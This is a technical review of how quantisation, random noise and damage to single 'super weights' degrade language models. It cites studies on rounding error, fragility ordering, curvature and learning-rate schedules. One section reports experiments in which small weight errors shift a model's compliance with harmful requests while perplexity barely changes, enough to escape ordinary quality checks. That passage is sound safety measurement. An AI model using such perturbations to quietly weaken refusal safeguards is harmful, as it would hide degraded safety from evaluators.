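Mixing precisions inside a matrix is awkward for hardware, so AWQ gets a similar effect by multiplying an important weight by s before rounding and dividing its input by s. With s = 2, the weight 0.014 becomes 0.028 and rounds to 0.03, which is equivalent to 0.015 with the halved input. The error falls from 0.004 to 0.001 here, and by half on average, as long as the larger weight doesn't make the rounding step coarser for its whole group. Doubling the most important 1% of channels lowered OPT-6.7B's perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92. Quadrupling them gave a slightly worse 12.36, because it made the step coarser in a fifth of the groups. AWQ therefore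 searches for the scaling that minimises each layer's output error on the calibration text.

### Replacing the rounding error with noise

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?*, tested the noise view by replacing rounding errors with random ones of the same total size. They measured how well two BLOOM and two LLaMA models predicted the last word of a passage. The BLOOM models did about as well with noise as with rounding, but the LLaMA models did much worse with noise.

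The shape of the noise distribution made little difference, with normally distributed errors, uniformly distributed errors and errors of constant size with random signs all giving similar results. Which values received the largest errors mattered a great deal. Errors proportional to the size of each value did the least harm in every model, while errors that were largest on the smallest values almost destroyed performance. Rounding with a shared step lies between these extremes, since its errors are roughly independent of a value's size.

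This experiment simulated eight-bit rounding of both the weights and the signals passing between matrices. Errors in the signals may have caused much of the damage, so the result doesn't settle what happens when only the weights are rounded, to four bits.

Other evidence suggests that many different errors have similar effects on ordinary text. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pairs of quantisation methods at three to four bits and found an average correlation of 0.82 between their errors across passages of web text. The passages with the largest errors under one method therefore tend to have the largest errors under another. *Taming Sensitive Weights* (Wang and Yang, 2025) fine-tuned models while adding random noise to their most sensitive weights. After this training, plain four-bit rounding of LLaMA2-7B did about as well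 as GPTQ, so random noise must resemble rounding error closely enough that training with one helps the model tolerate the other.

### The real error and its mirror image

In November 2026, Kaya tested this more directly on three small chat models. Four-bit round-to-nearest quantisation had changed how often two of them complied with harmful requests. One had become more compliant on one test, and the other less compliant on a different test.

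For the two that changed, Kaya subtracted the original weights W from the rounded ones to get the exact rounding error E, then used it to build new sixteen-bit models. One model, W − E, reverses every error. Others add half or twice the error. Three more shuffle the errors within each group of 64 weights, and another three replace them with Gaussian noise of the same total size in each row. As a check, Kaya also built W + E, which closely reproduced both changes.

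The table gives the rise in cross-entropy on harmless replies and the change in the rate of compliance, in percentage points:

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B: cross-entropy | Qwen2.5-3B: compliance | Llama-3.2-3B: cross-entropy | Llama-3.2-3B: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real four-bit error | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| Half the real error | 0.033 | +2.7 | 0.005 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | 0.855 | +10.7 | 0.224 | −17.8 |
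| Mirror image | 0.131 | −3.0 | 0.061 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, average of three | 0.167 | +0.6 | 0.067 | −4.8 |
| Gaussian, average of three | 0.161 | +0.2 | 0.064 | +2.5 |

Averaged over all six random versions, compliance changed by only +0.4 points in Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 points in Llama-3.2-3B. The real error had a much larger effect. The estimated effect changed sign when Kaya reversed the error, although neither reversed version individually differs significantly from the original model.

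Half the error produced about half the change in compliance but only 23% of the rise in cross-entropy in Qwen2.5-3B, and 13% in Llama-3.2-3B. A simple approximation explains most of this. If g holds the effect of each weight on the margin between complying and refusing, a small error E changes that margin by about

g · E

The effect is linear in the error E, so reversing E reverses the effect and halving E halves it. Average cross-entropy has almost no linear term near a minimum, so it grows at least as fast as the square of the error. A small error can therefore change a particular behaviour while hardly changing perplexity. With the error at half strength, Llama-3.2-3B was 5.8 points less compliant, but its cross-entropy rose by only 0.005, an increase that an ordinary quality check would probably miss.

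The same approximation applies to random errors. Their effects cancel when averaged over many draws, but each draw still has an effect. Six random versions changed Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, and three of those changes were clearly different from zero. The real rounding error changed it by −10.3 points, which is outside that range, but Kaya ran the full set of controls only on the two models that four-bit rounding had already changed significantly, and this selection favours large effects. The experiment shows that the direction of a change depends on the particular error, but it is weaker evidence that rounding errors disrupt refusal more than random ones do.

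Shuffling the errors may also preserve part of Llama-3.2-3B's change. Its three shuffled versions average −4.8 points, nearly half the real effect, while the Gaussian versions average +2.5. Shuffling keeps the same error values in each group of weights, so how errors are distributed between groups may matter as well as their exact arrangement. With three draws of each kind, this result could easily be due to chance.

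Kaya also looked for a common internal cause, using a direction in the hidden state that earlier research had linked to refusal. The real error shifted both models' hidden states the expected way along this direction. But the hidden states of several versions whose behaviour had not changed also shifted along it, so this measurement doesn't predict which quantised models will behave differently.

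The labels are another source of uncertainty. An automatic judge agreed with human labels on 78 to 90% of replies, depending on the model. Agreement corrected for chance was only 0.50 to 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kaya was the only human labeller and did not label replies from the mirror, scaled or random versions, so the results in those rows depend entirely on the judge's labels.

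All these replies also used greedy decoding. With random sampling, two runs of the original Qwen2.5-3B received different labels on 15.1% of prompts, and a run of the original and a run of the four-bit copy differed on 18.1%. Sampling can therefore affect any single reply more than rounding does.

### Four-bit copies that behave differently

If the particular error decides the direction of a change, different methods should give different results at the same bit width, and in Kaya's tests they did:

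| Four-bit version | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B: compliance | Llama-3.2-3B: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Q4_K_M, a popular llama.cpp format, did not significantly change compliance in either model. Its extra half bit per weight does not fully explain this, because round-to-nearest with smaller groups also uses 5.00 bits and still raised Qwen2.5-3B's compliance by 4.1 points. General quality does not explain the results in the table either. Of the working versions, MXFP4 raised cross-entropy the most in both models, but it significantly changed compliance only in Llama-3.2-3B.

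Kaya ran Q4_K_M in a different program from the others and compared it with a full-precision copy in that program. The two programs did not differ significantly at full precision. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) supports treating software as a minor factor. In two decision models, Q4_K_M and NVFP4 each flipped more decisions than restarting or changing the program did, by about five percentage points or more in every comparison.

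Kaya also cites an audit by Kadadekar (2026), *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy under Quantization*, in which no Q4_K_M version changed refusal by more than 3 points, while some other versions changed it by up to 57. Those other versions included two- and three-bit ones, so the comparison overstates how safe Q4_K_M is.

Pooling results from several models can hide changes in opposite directions. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a group of small models refused 18.6% of harmless requests at sixteen bits and 19.1% at four, but the refusal rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

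### Scatter, shrinkage and a common shift

We can describe the effect of rounding on many decisions at once by comparing each margin before rounding, m, with the margin afterwards, m′:

m′ = c × m + b + scatter

If the error is pure noise, c = 1 and b = 0, and rounding only scatters the margins around their old values. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) found almost exactly this in two models that fill in many tokens in parallel, with both weights and signals at four bits. Where the margin was below 0.1, the token flipped 47% of the time in one model and 51% in the other, which is close to chance. A Gaussian curve matched the flip rates to within a percentage point on average.

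The Gaussian curve fits some cases less well. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports that it predicts too many flips in reward models, which score replies during training. In *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips under Post-Training Quantization*, Kaya, Razan and Shivam (2026) compared random weight noise with real four-bit error on the first token of a reply and found that the noise predicted too few flips. The refusals that broke were the ones that were weakest in the original model.

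Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose a different account in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. According to both Kaya and *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), its main claim is that quantisation shrinks margins, multiplying them by a factor c that is usually below 1, and that a straight line predicts the flip rates of 16 language models. Shrinkage alone can't flip an answer, because a positive margin stays positive. At c = 0.8, for example, a margin of 0.1 becomes 0.08. But adding an offset of b = −0.3 as well turns every margin between 0 and 0.375 negative.

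*Sirius-Tiamat* tests the straight line on a small text encoder that makes each decision in one pass. The slope c stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, so the margins hardly shrank. They shifted downwards together, with the intercept b going from −0.02 at eight bits to −1.23 at three, and the scatter grew. This shows that rounding doesn't always shrink margins, but the claim about language models could still hold, because the encoder doesn't generate text.

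Kaya's results for Llama-3.2-3B also look like a common shift. Round-to-nearest changed the label on 67 of 400 prompts, and 54 of those changes were toward refusing. Random scatter around close decisions would have split the changes much more evenly. Q4_K_M changed 11.5% of the same model's labels, but with no clear overall direction.

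## How abilities decline as damage grows, and why some models hold out longer

Rounding a model to four bits tests only one amount of damage. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) increased the damage step by step until little ability remained, and recorded which tasks failed first.

Wang and Bagci tested eight conversational models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and fixed their main predictions and pass marks in advance. They damaged the models in seven ways. Four were random: adding Gaussian noise to the weights, zeroing weights, silencing neurons in the feed-forward parts, and removing whole blocks. The other three were compression methods that use calibration text: GPTQ and the pruning methods Wanda and SparseGPT. Each model answered 300 questions on each of 16 tasks, such as adding numbers, naming capital cities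 and answering science questions.

The noise ranged from 1.8% to 46% of the spread of the weights in each matrix, a range that includes the 9.5% error of four-bit rounding. Zeroing a random share p of the weights gives a relative error of √p, so zeroing 0.46% to 24% of them gives errors of about 7% to 49%.

### One strength for the damage, one fragility for each task

A model that guesses among four options still scores 25%, so Wang and Bagci measured the share of above-chance ability that remains:

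c = (accuracy − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

They then fitted the formula

c ≈ exp(−n × h(d))

where d is the dose. The strength h(d) is the same for every task, and the fragility n of a task is the same at every dose. Suppose two four-option tasks both start at 85%, and their fragilities are 0.5 and 2:

| Strength of damage h | Task A (n = 0.5) | Task B (n = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 85% |
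| 0.2 | 79% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 47% |
| 1 | 61% | 33% |
| 2 | 47% | 26% |

If a damaged copy scores 72% on task A, h must be about 0.5, and the formula predicts 47% on task B. The prediction doesn't depend on what caused the damage.

For noise, zeroing and silenced neurons, the formula explained 87 to 95% of the variation in each model, excluding points where almost all or almost none of the ability remained. For the compression methods, it explained 70 to 93%. Using one set of fragilities for all seven kinds of damage lowered the figure to between 72 and 82%, so the kind of damage makes some difference.

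### The same tasks fail first

If two kinds of damage affect tasks in the same order, their fragilities should be strongly correlated:

| Comparison | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Two kinds of random damage, same model | 0.90 |
| Compression and random damage, same model | 0.875 |
| Same random damage, two models | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Wanda, two models | 0.92 |
| SparseGPT, two models | 0.93 |
| GPTQ, two models | 0.095 |

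A few very easy or very hard tasks could produce high correlations on their own. Without the three sturdiest tasks and the most fragile one, the correlation between compression and random damage was still 0.73. With the task labels shuffled, the correlation was below 0.19 in 95% of trials.

Accuracy starts well above chance on these tasks, and a rounding error and its mirror image both push some correct answers below their rivals. A compliance test contains replies on both sides of the boundary, so the overall rate can move in either direction. This difference may explain the apparent conflict with Kaya's experiments on real and mirrored rounding errors, where reversing the error reversed the change in compliance.

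The order is also much less stable for individual questions. The correlation between which questions survived one kind of random damage and which survived another was only 0.17 to 0.33, depending on the model. Agreement was only slightly better between two random draws of the same kind of damage, so most of the disagreement comes from the draw rather than the kind of damage.

The order is more stable when results are averaged over many draws. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, added noise to the weights of LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-weight model, and had it name pictures. They repeated the test with 50 random seeds, and the pictures' error rates in one half of the seeds correlated with those in the other half at above 0.998.

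The formula can also predict how much ability a compressed model keeps. Wang and Bagci estimated h from four tasks and predicted accuracy on the other twelve, using fragilities measured under random damage. The median error was 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 when they assumed that every task loses the same share of its ability. With fragilities from other model families, the median error was 12 to 12.5 points.

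This missed the preregistered target of 10 points. However, two random draws of the same damage at the same dose differed by 11.7 points, so a much better prediction may not be possible for a single damaged copy.

### Where the shared order fails

Under GPTQ, abilities declined in roughly each model's own order, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.90, but the order in one model barely predicted the order in another. This evidence is thin because Wang and Bagci had only three or four GPTQ settings per model, between four and two bits, and could compare only six pairs of models. In a side test, random two-bit quantisation mostly followed the order seen under other random damage, but agreed poorly with it in Qwen2.5-7B, so poor agreement may not be specific to GPTQ.

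The pattern did not hold for long answers either. Wang and Bagci tested four models on maths with a chain of thought, programming, instruction following and function calls, under noise and Wanda. Only ten of the 16 combinations of task and model kept roughly the same rank under both kinds of damage, short of the 12 they required. Maths with a chain of thought became more fragile under Wanda in three of the four models. The formula is therefore a poor guide to the reasoning models in which four-bit rounding lengthens the chain of thought.

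There is also no easy way to measure h without test questions. Wang and Bagci tried to predict the loss of ability from KL divergence on a fixed text, fitting the relationship on seven models and testing it on the eighth. Their predictions were worse than always guessing the average loss of ability. The same KL divergence can evidently accompany very different losses of ability in different models.

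### Why margins predict survival

For each task, Wang and Bagci measured the undamaged model's average margin between the correct answer and the best wrong one. Tasks with smaller margins failed earlier in every model, and the margin explained a median of 63% of the variation in fragility between tasks. Original accuracy was a weaker predictor in six of seven models. Two tasks can have the same accuracy while one has much wider margins.

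Suppose a correct answer has margin m and the damage changes that margin by σ × ξ. Here σ is the size of the disturbance, and ξ is a random number with the same distribution at every dose. The answer survives as long as

m + σξ > 0

As with noise in the output head, its chance of survival depends only on the ratio m/σ. If μ is the typical margin of a task, the remaining ability c is some function of μ/σ. But the fitted formula requires −ln c to be a product of one number for the task and one for the dose. A function of a ratio can be split that way only if it is a power, which gives

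n ∝ 1/μ^β and h ∝ σ^β

Across the eight models, the median β was 1.95. When β is 2, halving the margin makes a task four times as fragile, which is the difference between tasks A and B.

This rule is approximate, and β ranged from 0.74 to 3.07 between models. It may vary because the effective exponent depends on the margin. In the simplest version of the argument, with Gaussian disturbances and two options, the exponent is about 1.3 for margins between 0.5σ and σ, and about 3 for margins between σ and 2σ. A value near 2 may reflect the range of margins and doses in the study.

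It helps explain why damage can seem harmless and then suddenly become severe. If h grows with the square of the error, an error a tenth as large does about a hundredth of the damage. The rounding step is a seventh of the group's largest weight in the INT4 scheme, a third of that weight at three bits, and equal to it at two bits. A task that keeps 98% of its ability at four bits would then keep roughly 90% at three bits and 37% at two.

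### Rare facts

Within a task, models tend to lose facts with rare answers first. Wang and Bagci counted how often each country and its capital appear together in Dolma, an open collection of training text with 2.6 trillion tokens. Among capitals that the undamaged model knew, the median correlation between this count and survival was 0.42. For science questions, the correlation between the answer's own frequency and survival was 0.38.

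A control test had the model copy three-digit codes from the prompt. A code's frequency in the training text barely predicted whether the model could still copy it (0.08). Rarity therefore seems to matter mainly for answers that the model must recall from its weights.

The frequency of the capital mattered much more than the frequency of the country. The capital's frequency correlated with survival at 0.48 to 0.70 when the country's frequency was held constant, while the country's frequency correlated at only −0.22 to 0.18 when the capital's was held constant. This may explain why *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. According to Wang and Bagci, it grouped questions by how well known their subject was and found that compression spared questions about obscure subjects.

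The measured margins don't account for the whole effect of rarity, though rare facts might have smaller margins. When the model had to write the answer itself, a fact's margin before compression correlated at only 0.09 to 0.13 with whether the fact survived. Wang and Bagci measured that margin by comparing a few listed answers, but a model that writes a capital's name has to rank it above every other continuation.

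### Noise and the curvature of the loss

Margins explain why the same model can still do some tasks after it fails at others. To compare whole models, we can measure how quickly the loss (the average cross-entropy) rises as the weights move away from their trained values.

Let g(i) be the slope of the loss L with respect to weight i. The Hessian H contains the second derivatives, which describe how the loss curves. For a small error ε,

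L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + Σ g(i) ε(i) + ½ Σ H(i,j) ε(i) ε(j)

where the last sum runs over all pairs of weights. Now let every ε(i) be independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance s². The slope term averages to zero, and so does every product of two different errors. Only the terms with i = j remain, each with an average of s² × H(i,i), so

expected rise in loss ≈ ½ s² × tr(H)

The trace tr(H) is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. If a model had two weights with curvatures of 100 and 1, noise with s = 0.1 would raise the loss by ½ × 0.01 × 101, or about 0.5. In a second model with curvatures of 10 and 1, the same noise would raise the loss by 0.055. Researchers call the region around the second model's weights flatter.

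The trace is a fair comparison only if the weights have similar sizes. Doubling all the weights in a matrix may change nothing if the model rescales the result afterwards, yet it divides the curvature by four. For noise with a relative size of t in a matrix W with d weights, the rise is

½ t² × ‖W‖² × tr(H) / d

where tr(H) now covers only that matrix. This doesn't depend on the units. It also has the same form as the rule that Malinovskii and colleagues used to design HIGGS.

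The quadratic approximation fails when the noise is large enough for higher derivatives to matter. With Gaussian noise, the next term that doesn't average to zero grows with s⁴. If the approximation holds, doubling the error should quadruple the rise in loss. When Kaya doubled the real four-bit error, cross-entropy rose 5.9 times as much in both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. This test used scaled rounding errors rather than fresh random noise, but it suggests that the approximation is already unreliable at about twice the error of four-bit rounding.

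The formula also describes an average over independent errors, so it can't predict the effect of one very large error in a single weight, or of rounding errors that line up with a direction in which the loss is steep.

### Does longer training make models fragile?

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, then added Gaussian noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more tokens a model had trained on, the more the noise raised its perplexity.

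At first, the benefit of extra training outweighed the added sensitivity. Beyond some number of tokens, further training made the noisy model worse, even though the undamaged model kept improving. With larger noise, this decline began after fewer tokens.

Springer and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple network of two linear layers, which learns features one after another, from strong to weak. Learning a feature of strength a removes a² from the loss. But noise of size γ in both layers can now distort that feature, which adds 2dγ²a, where d is the width of the layers. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the added loss is 0.5a:

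| Strength of the new feature | Loss removed | Loss added by noise | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.15 | +0.06 |

Late in training, the network learns mostly weak features, which do more harm than good under noise. A language model is far more complicated, so this result shows that the effect is possible but doesn't establish that weak features cause it in language models.

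Evidence from larger models is mixed. After Springer and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 2% worse on standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They saw no such decline in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens. Unlike noise or rounding, fine-tuning changes weights in a deliberate direction, so these results are only indirect evidence about how models respond to either.

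### The learning rate as a rival explanation

In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue that earlier work attributed an effect of the learning rate to the amount of data. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and developers usually lower it toward the end of training. A cosine schedule lowers it gradually throughout, while a warmup-stable-decay schedule keeps it constant for most of the run and then lowers it quickly.

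One study used GPTQ to quantise hundreds of saved versions of openly developed models to three and four bits. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, was trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. Its quantisation error rose early on, stayed roughly level for most of that time, and jumped when the learning rate began to fall.

Comparing saved versions of one model can't isolate the effect of the learning rate, because other things, such as the data, also change late in training. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues therefore trained a model with 160 million weights on up to 100 billion tokens of the same data, and lowered the learning rate at several points. The quantisation error jumped each time, and the finished models had similar errors whether they trained on about 10 billion tokens or 100 billion.

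They also repeated an experiment from *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024). Models trained on more tokens again had larger quantisation errors with the original cosine schedule. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the error grew more slowly in a 70-million-weight model and didn't grow in a 160-million-weight one.

A higher peak learning rate also reduced the damage from quantisation. Two versions had similar loss at full precision, but after quantisation the one trained with a peak rate of 0.003 had a lower loss than the one trained with 0.001. The same pattern appeared in OLMo2-7B after 300 billion tokens.

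Curvature offers a plausible reason. In plain gradient descent, a weight at distance x from the bottom of a valley with curvature λ moves to (1 − ηλ)x after one step with learning rate η. At η = 0.1 and λ = 25, each step multiplies the distance by −1.5, so the weight is thrown out of the valley. At η = 0.01 the factor is 0.75, and the weight settles. A high learning rate therefore keeps the model out of sharp valleys, and lowering it lets the model enter them. (Language models use more complex optimisers, for which the exact limit differs.)

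The measurements fit this account. In the 160-million-weight model, the trace of the Hessian stayed stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the learning rate fell, much like the quantisation error. Higher learning rates gave a smaller trace. GPTQ moved the weights further in models trained at higher rates, but the loss rose less because the loss surface around the weights was flatter.

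These results may not overturn those of Springer and colleagues, who found that longer training made small models more fragile. Their models all finished with a learning rate of zero, so a difference in the final rate can't explain that finding. The shape of the schedule still could, because a longer cosine schedule spends more steps at low learning rates. Their most heavily trained 30-million-weight model also saw more than 4,000 tokens per weight, compared with about 600 for the 160-million-weight model of Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, and longer training may matter more at such extremes.

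The learning rate seems to be the better-supported cause at ordinary training lengths, because changing it alone changes the outcome. A better test of very long training would keep one run at a constant learning rate for thousands of tokens per weight, branch off copies at several points, and lower the rate only in those copies.

### Training a model to tolerate damage

Since lowering the learning rate makes a model more fragile, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues instead kept it constant and averaged the weights of the latest five saved versions, taken 500 steps apart. At full precision, the averaged model performed worse than models trained with a lowered learning rate. After three-bit quantisation, it had a lower loss than all of them.

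The developers of OLMo2, a released model, also averaged several versions trained on different data, and the result had less quantisation error than any of those versions. Stronger weight decay, which continually pulls weights toward zero, reduced the error too, but by less than a higher learning rate did.

A more direct method is sharpness-aware training, which looks for weights at which the loss stays low after small changes. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) applied it to 60-million-weight models trained on 12 to 192 billion tokens. At 192 billion tokens, the loss increase from four-bit quantisation was two to three times smaller than with ordinary training. Sharpness-aware training also made the models more robust to Gaussian noise. Quantisation became much more damaging as the number of tokens grew, as Springer and colleagues also found.

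The gains were smaller in *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026). Four-bit rounding raised the perplexity of Pythia-70M by 10.96% after training with the optimiser Muon, and by 10.20% with a sharpness-aware version. With AdamW, a more common optimiser, sharpness-aware training reduced the increase from 11.12% to about 10.4%. It gave no benefit with plain stochastic gradient descent. Flatness can evidently be improved on purpose, but the benefit varies greatly with the training setup.

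Adding random noise to the weights during training should have a similar effect. By the formula above, the average loss under noise is approximately

L(w) + ½ s² × tr(H)

so training that minimises this average also penalises curvature. This may be why Wang and Yang's noisy fine-tuning made plain four-bit rounding about as good as GPTQ.

Training at four bits from the start rounds the weights each time the model runs, so it directly lowers the loss of the rounded model. Storing the finished model in the same format then doesn't increase the loss. But this doesn't necessarily make the model robust to other damage. When random noise is added during training, it changes at every step, so training has to find weights that work with many different errors. Rounding error depends only on the weights, so training can adapt to that particular error while leaving the model sensitive to others. Adding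 equal noise to a four-bit model and a sixteen-bit model trained on the same data would show how far the four-bit model's robustness extends.

### Width and number of weights

Larger models usually lose less ability when quantised, as Zhou and colleagues found when they rounded Qwen3 models to three and four bits. The number of weights may not be the cause. The OLMo2 models, for example, have 1 to 32 billion weights and were trained on 4 to 6 trillion tokens, so the smallest had at least 4,000 training tokens per weight and the largest fewer than 200. Comparing models within that family can't separate the effect of size from that of more training per weight.

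There is a reason why width could help. Suppose a row of d weights w multiplies an input x, and independent noise changes the weights by a relative amount t. The error in the result, relative to the correct result, is typically

t / (√d × |cos θ|)

where θ is the angle between w and x. If the two are unrelated, |cos θ| is around 1/√d, and the relative error is about t at any width. If training has aligned them so that the cosine is 0.1, then at a width of 5,000 a weight error of 9.5% becomes an output error of only 1.3%. Extra width therefore helps only if the model learns to use it in this way.

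Experiments on image classifiers also suggest that extra width helps only with the right kind of training. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, trained pairs of networks separately and averaged their weights, which normally ruins performance. When they made the networks 16 to 32 times wider, the averaged network lost only 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points of accuracy.

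The averaged network behaved like a combination of the two originals, which requires each network's weights to respond very little to the other's internal signals. Ito and colleagues attribute this to weight matrices that act strongly in only a few directions (low rank), which leaves plenty of room in a wide network for the two sets of directions to barely overlap. When they weakened weight decay during training, the matrices acted strongly in more directions and averaging no longer worked, even in wide networks.

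Averaging two small image classifiers is very different from adding noise to a language model. To test whether width matters in the same way for language models, researchers would need to train models of several widths with the same number of tokens per weight and comparable learning-rate schedules, then add the same relative error to their weights.

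## Single weights and single bits that break a model

Rounding and random noise spread their damage over billions of weights, and most models still work afterwards. Damage to a single weight can be much worse if that weight is critical. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's weights to zero, and the model began to output gibberish. They called this kind of weight a super weight.

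| Change to Llama-7B | Perplexity (WikiText-2) | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| Super weight set to zero | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| 7,000 largest other weights set to zero | 6.08 | 69.2% |
| Super weight set to zero, its main effect restored | 721 | 50.1% |

Some of the 7,000 other weights are larger than the super weight, so size alone doesn't make it critical.

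### From one weight to an attention sink

Llama-7B's super weight is in the down_proj matrix of the third of the model's 32 blocks. Each output entry of this matrix is a sum of thousands of products, each a weight times an incoming signal. At the first token, one incoming signal is far larger than the others, and the super weight that multiplies it is also unusually large, so their product largely determines the sum. For example, if the signal is 400 and the weight is 2, their product is 800, while an ordinary product might be 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01.

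The result is a massive activation, an entry of the hidden state that can be 100,000 times larger than the others. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues (2024) found these values in many models and showed that they stay almost constant whatever the input. The value persists because later blocks only add to the hidden state. In Llama-7B, it keeps the same size and position through the following blocks, and setting the super weight to zero shrinks it by 75%.

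The massive activation then makes its token an attention sink. An attention head scores every available position, and a softmax converts the scores into shares of attention. The token with the massive activation gets a high score from almost any later position, so a head can put its attention there when nothing in the text is relevant to the head.

Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 5 and each of 20 other tokens a score of 0. The first token receives 88% of the attention and the others share 12%. If the first token's score falls to 0, the others share 95%. A head that added almost nothing to the hidden state now adds a mixture of 20 irrelevant tokens, and many other heads do the same at once.

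Removing the super weight makes Llama-7B's predictions less specific. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Across 500 prompts, the removal roughly doubled the probability of "the" and increased the probability of a full stop fivefold and a comma tenfold.

The massive activation explains only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the activation, the model regained about 42% of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because two of the seven restored scores match the original model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. On the other five benchmarks, the model regained 31%. The super weight also multiplies signals at every other token, and restoring one activation doesn't repair those.

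Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, traced the massive activation one step further back, to the two matrices that produce the signals entering down_proj. They picked the rows behind the five largest signals at the first token. In Llama-3-8B these rows hold about 41,000 weights, or 0.0005% of the model. They then either set those rows to zero or kept them and set every other row of the same two matrices to zero. The table gives perplexity averaged over three text collections:

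| Model | Intact | Five rows removed | All other rows removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.2 | 123 | 21 |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.4 | 7,707 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.6 | 1,135 | 5.8 |

In these blocks, five rows matter more than the thousands of others combined, and larger models are no safer. The other rows are still useful, since without them Llama-3-70B's average benchmark accuracy fell from 80.1% to 59.4%, a drop that its perplexity barely reflected.

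### Which models have super weights

The original result holds up well in the models where Yu and colleagues located super weights. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set the same weights to zero in five models:

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity (WikiText-2) | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
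| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

OLMo-1B's perplexity rose 3,663-fold, but this took two weights, so it doesn't show what either does alone.

In five more models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B, Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest weights instead, and perplexity and accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that super weights are not universal, but the experiment can't establish this because Yu and colleagues find super weights by looking for spikes in the signals entering and leaving down_proj, and large weights are often unrelated to those spikes. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are bigger than those in OLMo-1B (1.20 compared with 0.83), yet removing them has almost no effect. Searching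 for spikes in the same five models would be a fairer test.

Some models may also be safer because they don't depend on one entry of the hidden state. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the strongest entry from LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in many tokens in parallel, made it repeat the same tokens whatever the prompt. That entry was up to five times as large as the next largest. In Llama-3.1-8B, where no entry dominates, removing the strongest one lowered accuracy only slightly on a small set of maths problems.

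Super weights usually occur early in the network. Yu and colleagues say they always do, but one of the four they list for OLMo-7B is in the 25th of the model's 32 blocks. All four write into the same entry of the hidden state.

Mixture-of-experts models concentrate the same job in a few experts. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, looked for experts whose down_proj produced extreme values, and then removed them:

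| Model | Experts removed | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 → 59.86 | 70.2% → 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 → 10.75 | 60.3% → 43.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 → 6.23 | 67.8% → 49.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 3.33 → 5.18 | 75.6% → 1.8% |

Removing the same number of random experts changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 points. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, removing all three critical experts also eliminated the massive activations, and Su and colleagues report that the attention sinks collapse as a result. These results are good evidence for the same mechanism, but an expert contains millions of weights, so they don't show that one weight could break these models.

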